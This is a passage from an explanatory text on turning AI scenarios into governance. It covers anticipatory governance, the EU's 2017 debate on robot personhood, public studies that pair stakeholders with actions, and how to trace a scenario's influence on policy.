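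A scenario writer has a practical reason to separate the two kinds of claim. Suppose that in 2023 someone opposed the benefits agent mainly because it would make absurd mistakes. When a later version makes fewer mistakes than the caseworkers, the council will think it has answered the objection, and nobody will have prepared arguments about appeals or who owns the system. Bender tells her audience not to "hold space" for AI that might work elsewhere. That is sound advice for a university deciding what to buy this year, but writing a scenario about general AI largely involves taking that possibility seriously.

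### Signs in a text

Each sign below is a reason to look more closely. The last column gives an innocent case that looks much the same.

| Fault | Sign | Innocent case |
|---|---|---|
| Hype | The only source for what the machine can do is the company that sells it | The writer assumes the claim for the sake of argument and says so |
| Hype | A future benefit cancels a present cost, and nobody explains how the benefit will come about | The writer gives the steps, and a reader could check them |
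| Hype | The harm occurs only if the product works perfectly | The writer has also worked out what happens if it works badly |
| Distraction | The writer calls another problem trivial without looking at it | The text is simply about one subject |
| Distraction | The writer asks for money or time without saying what would go short | The money is new, or the institution has time to spare |
| Dismissal | The argument stops working if the reader deletes "just", "only" and "merely" | The word marks a real limit, such as a system that only reads text |
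| Dismissal | The examples of failure come from an old model, or one the writer doesn't name | The office in the story still uses that model |
| Dismissal | No result would change the writer's mind about what the machine can do | The claim is about what people deserve |

The sentence "General AI will soon decide every claim correctly, so the city can stop paying for its appeals office" shows two of the signs of hype. "A chatbot only guesses the next word, so it could never decide a claim" shows dismissal, and a successful trial in one office might refute it within a month. An opponent of the agent would do better to write that whoever decides a claim must be able to answer for the decision, because even a successful trial wouldn't refute that.

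## Taking a scenario into AI governance

A council can't vote on a story, so someone has to turn it into a proposal first. Suppose the writer of the benefits-office scenario sends it to the councillors, and Rita Bakker's missing €90 a month upsets several of them. The proposal could be a rule that the office has to ring people before it cuts their money. Whoever drafts it will leave out most of the story, possibly including the part that mattered.

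### Anticipatory governance

Anticipatory governance means preparing institutions to deal with a technology while people can still shape it, without relying on one prediction. The American political scientist David Guston developed the idea at Arizona State University's Center for Nanotechnology in Society. In *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, Guston (2010) traces "anticipate" to the Latin for taking something into possession beforehand, connects it with "capacity", and insists that it is not a synonym for "predict". A hospital with spare beds has this kind of capacity, even though its staff don't know which illnesses future patients will have.

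In Guston's programme, foresight produces several plausible futures, engagement gets the public to discuss them, and integration has social scientists work alongside laboratory researchers. He thinks these have to happen together, because citizens need futures to argue about and scientists need to hear what citizens value. He also complains that debates about new technology tend to be limited to two options, pursuing it or banning it. A scenario that ends with "so we must stop it" leaves out the options in between, which include licences, liability rules, standards, tests, treaties and codes of conduct.

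The centre's clearest result came from a workshop with a laboratory that was building a device to scan blood, urine or saliva for signs of disease before symptoms appear. After working through scenarios, the researchers changed what they were focusing on. The centre also held a citizens' forum on human enhancement in six places across the United States, and its staff talked to officials at bodies such as the Environmental Protection Agency. Guston doesn't name a rule that changed as a result, and he asks who would ever run such a forum with the aim of influencing policy. The difference makes sense, because the scientists had control over the work they were discussing and the citizens didn't. All of this evidence comes from the centre itself.

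Guston's later article *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) answers critics who said that nanotechnology was too vague to govern, that the public knew almost nothing about it, and that social scientists who worked closely with laboratories shared their hubris. The complaint about vagueness applies at least as well to general AI, though a written specification helps. The complaint about public ignorance has weakened now that so many people use AI. The complaint about closeness is as serious as ever, since the people best placed to influence an AI company often work for it.

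An institution can also prepare more cheaply, without scenarios, by keeping spare money, quick procedures and staff who notice trouble. These help it cope with many surprises that nobody imagined. But a scenario can show which procedure is too slow, and it can give a council a reason to keep money spare, which councils rarely do without one.

### What a story has to become

A scenario can reach rule-makers through an advisory report, a risk assessment, a public deliberation or a politician's speech, and it has to take a different form in each.

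| Route | What the scenario has to become | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory report | A question for a named body, with the law it concerns | Does a claimant's right to written reasons cover reasons that the agent composed after deciding? The city's lawyers have to answer before the contract comes up for renewal |
| Risk assessment | A test, with a trigger and a duty | If too few wronged claimants appeal, the office has to ring everyone it refuses |
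| Public deliberation | A list of who should do what, with the disagreements left in | Nearly everyone wants a person to judge hardship, but people are split over paying for it |
| Political speech | A promise that someone could visibly break | "From June, nobody will lose benefits without a phone call" |

The trigger takes the most work to set. In the scenario, the share of wronged claimants who appealed fell from 25% to 10%. The auditors find about 40 such claimants in their yearly sample, of whom about ten would have appealed at the old rate and about four at the new one. The council could set the trigger at six or fewer appeals. If people still appealed at the old rate, chance would set it off about one year in ten. If the rate had fallen to 10%, it would fail to go off about as often. A council that found this too unreliable could pay for a bigger sample.

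People can accept the trigger without believing the story. A councillor who thinks the scenario is nonsense can still agree to the count because, if they are right, it will only take up the auditors' time.

### Electronic persons

The idea of making robots legal persons began as a thought experiment and reached a parliament. A legal person, such as a company, can own property, make contracts and be sued. In 1992 the American law professor Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, looking after money on someone else's behalf. One difficulty was what would happen if the AI lost the money, since a human trustee has to pay. Solum was mostly testing what the law means by a person.

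In January 2015 the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group on robots, chaired by the Luxembourg politician Mady Delvaux. The committee also requested a foresight study from STOA, the Parliament's technology assessment panel. *How will robots change our lives?* (van Woensel, Kurrer and Kritikos, 2016) describes the study, which looked ahead to 2050 in three stages. Researchers first surveyed technical trends, such as robots in health care and farming. They then wrote exploratory scenarios with technical experts and social scientists. Finally, they did "legal backcasting", working back from an imagined future to the laws that would need changing.

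The resulting STOA briefing listed, for each of seven policy areas, the issues, the parliamentary committees concerned and the laws that might need review. This is a good model for an advisory report because a committee's staff could find the section relevant to them and start work. The abstract published with *CPS for community security and safety* (Henshaw and van Barneveld, 2016), a chapter of the study, warns that some impacts don't translate easily into legislation because people dispute whether they are harmful, who should answer for them and whether they are a private matter for the user.

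Delvaux presented a draft of *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* in May 2016, and the European Parliament adopted a much more cautious version under the same title in February 2017.

| Subject | Draft, May 2016 | Resolution, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | "Electronic persons with specific rights and obligations" | A possibility "in the long run", with a duty to make good any damage and no mention of rights |
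| A robot with more autonomy or ability to learn | Less responsibility for other people | More responsibility for its trainer |
| Liability | Strict liability as the rule | The Commission should assess whether to use strict liability or look to whoever could best reduce the risk |
| AI that surpasses human intellect | Possible within a few decades, with the survival of the species perhaps at stake | Possible in the long term |
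| Asimov's laws of robotics | Directed at designers, makers and operators until robots become self-aware, "if ever" | Directed at designers, makers and operators |

The European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, an official summary, gives the vote as 451 to 138 with 20 abstentions. Another count is 396 to 123 with 85 abstentions, still a comfortable majority. Members asked the European Commission to examine six options, the last of which was electronic personhood, but they did not vote to grant it. The resolution also states that for now "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot".

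The reasoning behind that option has the kind of gap Nordmann complained about. The resolution says that the traditional rules won't identify who should pay for the damage when a robot takes autonomous decisions. Yet two recitals earlier it accepts that owners or manufacturers could be strictly liable, meaning liable even if they weren't at fault. Under strict liability, a court needs to know that the robot caused the damage and who made or owned it, but not who was careless.

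Personhood wouldn't provide money for compensation either. The resolution's other options included compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, either of which could pay a victim whether or not the robot is a legal person. The best argument for personhood is that it would give the victim one defendant to sue, instead of, say, five companies in three countries that all blame one another. Companies can already be sued as legal persons without anyone having to think they are conscious.

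### The letter against it

Nathalie Nevejans, a French legal scholar, had already advised against robot personhood in the European Parliament's *European civil law rules in robotics*, a study for the same committee. When the option remained, she wrote an open letter to the Commission. In her appeal for signatures, *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission*, she says she modelled the letter on one of Elon Musk's. Euronews (2018) reported more than 150 signatories in April 2018, from robotics, law, medicine and ethics, and UP' Magazine later counted 220.

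The signatories called the idea "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" and said that science fiction had distorted the Parliament's view of robots. The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction* also quotes their complaint of "a superficial understanding" of how unpredictable robots are and how well they learn. The resolution's opening recital, which mentions Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion, the Golem and Čapek, is weak evidence of where the personhood clause came from, because deleting it would change nothing else in the resolution. The signatories' stronger objection, reported by the RENFORCE Blog (2018), was to the assumption that no human could be held liable for self-learning robots.

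They also argued that no existing model of legal personality fits. A robot whose status derived from that of human beings would acquire human rights, and one whose status derived from that of companies would need human beings to represent and direct it. This shows that a legislature couldn't copy either model unchanged, but it doesn't rule out a new model in which people manage a robot's insurance fund and appear in court for it.

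The practical objection is stronger. Personhood would shift responsibility from the owner or manufacturer to the robot, and another of the Parliament's options would have limited the liability of companies that paid into a fund. Suppose a robot burns down a warehouse worth €2 million and the fund holds €300,000. If nobody is liable beyond the fund, the warehouse owner would bear the other €1.7 million, and the company would have bought cheap protection from lawsuits.

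### What the law did instead

The Commission published its AI strategy on 25 April 2018, less than two weeks after Euronews reported on the letter, and it didn't propose electronic persons. Liability experts appointed by the Commission concluded in 2019 that autonomous systems didn't need legal personality, since people or companies can generally answer for the risks. In October 2020 the Parliament itself said that giving AI systems legal personality was unnecessary.

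The AI Act of 2024 puts its duties on the companies that provide AI systems and the organizations that use them. A new Product Liability Directive, also from 2024, treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It lets a court presume a defect when technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove. This addresses a complaint in the 2017 resolution that the old directive required an injured person to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. The Commission had also proposed a separate directive on liability for AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Rita Bakker would still get little help, because the new Product Liability Directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, and she lost benefit payments.

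The question that the Parliament asked in 2017 was still being discussed after its strangest answer, personhood for robots, had been dropped. It is harder to say what the scenarios contributed. Some influence is documented, since the resolution cites the foresight study and credits STOA's staff with helping to draft its ethical charter for robotics. But van Woensel and colleagues don't mention personhood when they describe the study's conclusions, which they list as accountability, liability, data ownership and privacy.

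The draft also used the phrase "soft impacts", in quotation marks, about human dignity. The term is central to Swierstra's *Identifying the normative challenges posed by technology's 'soft' impacts* (2015), and STOA's *Ethical aspects of cyber-physical systems* (2016) had a "soft impact" stage. Maastricht University, where Swierstra worked, lists the STOA study's scenario workshop among its researchers' activities, dated three months before the draft. This makes a connection likely but doesn't show who added the phrase. The adopted recitals on dignity don't use it.

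The letter's influence is uncertain because the Commission was already drafting its strategy when the letter arrived and might have left personhood out anyway.

### Asking the public who should act

In the robot case, politicians and experts did nearly all the talking. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, worked with members of the public to try to turn stories into policy proposals. GPT-4 wrote the short stories, which described ten kinds of harm that generative AI might do through the news, such as manipulation, unemployment and addiction. Forty Americans each read three stories and, for each story, named four people or organizations that could prevent the harm and said what each should do. The researchers merged duplicates, which left 228 proposals involving 12 kinds of actor and 41 kinds of action. Another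 86 people then rated their agreement with a sample of the proposals and the urgency of each.

| Actor | Share of all proposals | Share of the five most urgent for each harm |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 27% | 10% |
| Technology companies | 26% | 22% |
| News publishers | 21% | 36% |
| Schools | 9% | 18% |

People thought of the government first but didn't give its tasks the highest priority. They wanted publishers to check facts and schools to teach pupils about AI's harms, and they put bans and strict limits near the bottom. Only one participant suggested that companies should need users' consent to train personalization software on their data, but raters gave the idea 6.24 out of 7.

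The ratings are less precise than they look. Each proposal received about 16 ratings on average, so a typical score could easily be off by 0.7 points, and the participants weren't a representative sample. They also agreed with nearly every proposal, giving an average rating of 5.65 out of 7. Nobody told them what any proposal would cost, and most people will support more fact-checking if they don't have to pay for it. A council could instead ask people to divide a fixed budget among the proposals.

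Barnett and colleagues had a language model turn the results into one-page fact sheets for policymakers. Natali Helberger, a member of the team who has advised European institutions, checked whether the sheets were useful. The team worried about some of the proposals, especially one for governments to punish people for false information, which could be used for censorship. The study shows how to produce advice, but the team hasn't tested the sheets with policymakers, so it's unknown whether anyone would use them.

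The researchers also removed suggestions that no policy could carry out, such as families encouraging one another to take time off from AI and talk about the news together. This is understandable in a fact sheet for ministers, but readers of the sheets would not learn that some people wanted their relatives, rather than the state, to act.

Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos propose a similar use of stories in risk assessment, which they call "scenario-based sociotechnical envisioning". EU law requires the largest online platforms and the makers of the most powerful AI models to assess systemic risks, meaning harms on the scale of a whole society. Companies tend to work through checklists of known problems. Stories from many kinds of people could add problems missing from these lists, which was also the aim of the team's earlier surveys on news and chatbots. The method is still a proposal,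 and the surveys don't show that a company or regulator would assess risks differently after reading the stories.

Companies that sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI have to write scenarios for each systemic risk they identify, and they may release a model only if the risk meets criteria for what is acceptable. Each company writes its own scenarios and sets its own criteria, which is a weakness even though the EU's AI Office supervises. A company could satisfy the wording with scenarios in which its safeguards always work. Letting outsiders contribute some of the scenarios would make that harder.

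### Scenarios from governments

Before the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the UK's Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030, including one called "AI Disappoints". The office drew on outside experts as well as officials. The scenarios differ in how capable AI becomes, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how well countries cooperate. In 2026, the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, published four paths to 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates.

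Officials can test a policy by asking how it would do in each scenario in such a set. For example, the benefits council's plan to have officials check the agent's refusals works if progress stalls, because the agent still makes mistakes that an official can spot. If progress accelerates, the officials may no longer be able to follow the agent's reasoning, and the council would do better to spend the money on appeals. A council that doesn't know which to expect could sign a two-year contract instead of a ten-year one. As of late 2026, the disappointing scenario looks like a poor forecast of what AI can do, but it was sensible to include it in 2023.

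Both exercises have an obvious audience, and the British one was published before a summit, so delegates could have read its scenarios. To show that the scenarios changed a policy, a researcher would need an earlier version of the policy and an official's explanation of why it changed.

Miles Brundage, who wrote his doctoral thesis under Guston, complains that many AI scenarios are "free floating", with no particular decision in view. *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage 2019) compares AI with energy, where a US government agency regularly publishes data and analysis, and researchers can set a new scenario beside older ones. People writing AI scenarios mostly started from scratch. A 2005 collection on the next 25 years of AI mentioned neural networks once in passing, though they now underlie almost everything in the field. Brundage doesn't think better methods would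 have predicted their rise in detail, but someone could have listed it as a possibility.

He also admits that regular scenarios haven't solved climate change. They give people who disagree about energy a common set of assumptions to argue over, but a minister may still ignore the scenarios.

### When the future has already been settled

A scenario can also narrow the options that officials consider. Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026), in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, look for this in three EU texts: the 2019 ethics guidelines by an appointed expert group, the AI Act and the 2025 code of practice. They read each text closely for eight things, including the future it presents as desirable, who it assigns responsibility to and whether it presents AI as a problem or a solution.

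Oleart and Flores Moleón read the Act as assuming that AI will spread through almost every part of society and do good there once regulators have managed the risks, which leaves only the question of how to manage them. The code narrows the discussion further, to documents, tests and thresholds that companies draw up. The 2019 guidelines had included broader requirements, such as attention to the environment and a process in which people outside the industry could take part. Oleart and Flores Moleón also ask which humans the EU means when it calls its approach "human-centric", since the owners of AI companies and the badly paid workers who label their data have conflicting interests.

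A council can easily make the same move. Suppose its strategy begins, "As AI takes over routine decisions, the city must make the transition fair." The natural options are then staff training, audits and clearer letters. Nobody suggests hiring more caseworkers or simplifying the benefit rules so that there is less to decide, though simpler rules might help claimants more than any software. These ideas are missing because the strategy assumes from the start that AI will take over the decisions, not because anyone argued against them.

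Oleart and Flores Moleón overstate how much the EU has left out. They say the Act never acknowledges the environmental impact of AI systems, but it requires the makers of general-purpose models to document how much energy those models use. It also bans some uses, such as software that reads employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. A law that treated the spread of AI as inevitable would have no reason to ban any uses. The three texts also have different purposes, and an ethics report has more room for ideals than a compliance code, so some of the narrowing may come from the type of document.

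They go further and call "human-centric" a form of "political bullshit", meaning talk that aims to deceive the public and avoid hard trade-offs. A close reading can show that a phrase is vague, but not why someone chose it. They do cite technology companies' record spending on lobbying in Brussels, which shows that the companies had the means to influence the texts. To show that the companies succeeded, a researcher would have to match a company's suggested wording to a change between drafts.

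In a 2025 plan, the Commission said it expected the next generation of models to bring a leap towards AGI "matching human capabilities". Oleart and Flores Moleón call AGI a myth, which is a poor guess about the technology in 2026. But they are right to be suspicious of the Commission's sentence, because it puts general AI into an official plan without a scenario. Readers can't learn from it who will own the machine or which decisions people will keep.

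### Finding the trace

The film *WarGames* is probably the best-documented case of a story about a thinking machine changing policy. In it, a teenager breaks into a military computer that nearly starts a nuclear war. The journalist Fred Kaplan recounts in *Dark Territory* (2016) that Ronald Reagan watched the film in June 1983 and asked his most senior general whether something like that could really happen. A week later, the general told him the problem was much worse than that. Fifteen months afterwards, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

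This is good evidence because there is a question, a person who had to answer it and a document that resulted. It also shows how much of a scenario can be left out of the policy it prompts. The film's computer learns that nuclear war is a game nobody can win, but that idea played no part in the directive.

Brundage describes how OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, from the smallest version to the largest, after staff had tried to imagine how people might misuse it. Here too, the imagined harms can be linked to a decision, although the account comes from one of the people involved. OpenAI reported little misuse, which could mean that the caution worked or that it wasn't necessary.

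Other links between scenarios and policy are weaker. US vice president JD Vance said in a 2025 interview that he had read *AI 2027*, but that does not show that he acted on it. Similar wording is even weaker evidence. If a bill requires an off switch for advanced AI, whoever drafted it may have read MIRI's warning, seen a film or thought of the idea independently.

It is not yet clear whether scenarios or critical scholarship influenced the 2026 proposals on advanced AI. Bills seldom have footnotes, so a researcher would also need related documents, such as impact assessments, consultation responses, witness lists and successive drafts. A scenario could still have had an influence without being cited, because officials pick up ideas in conversation and forget where they came from.

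Writers can make their influence easier to trace. The writer of the benefits-office scenario could send the council a short numbered list of proposed rule changes with the story, and keep a copy of the rules as they stood that day. If the phone call appears in the next draft, someone can ask the official who added it where the idea came from.
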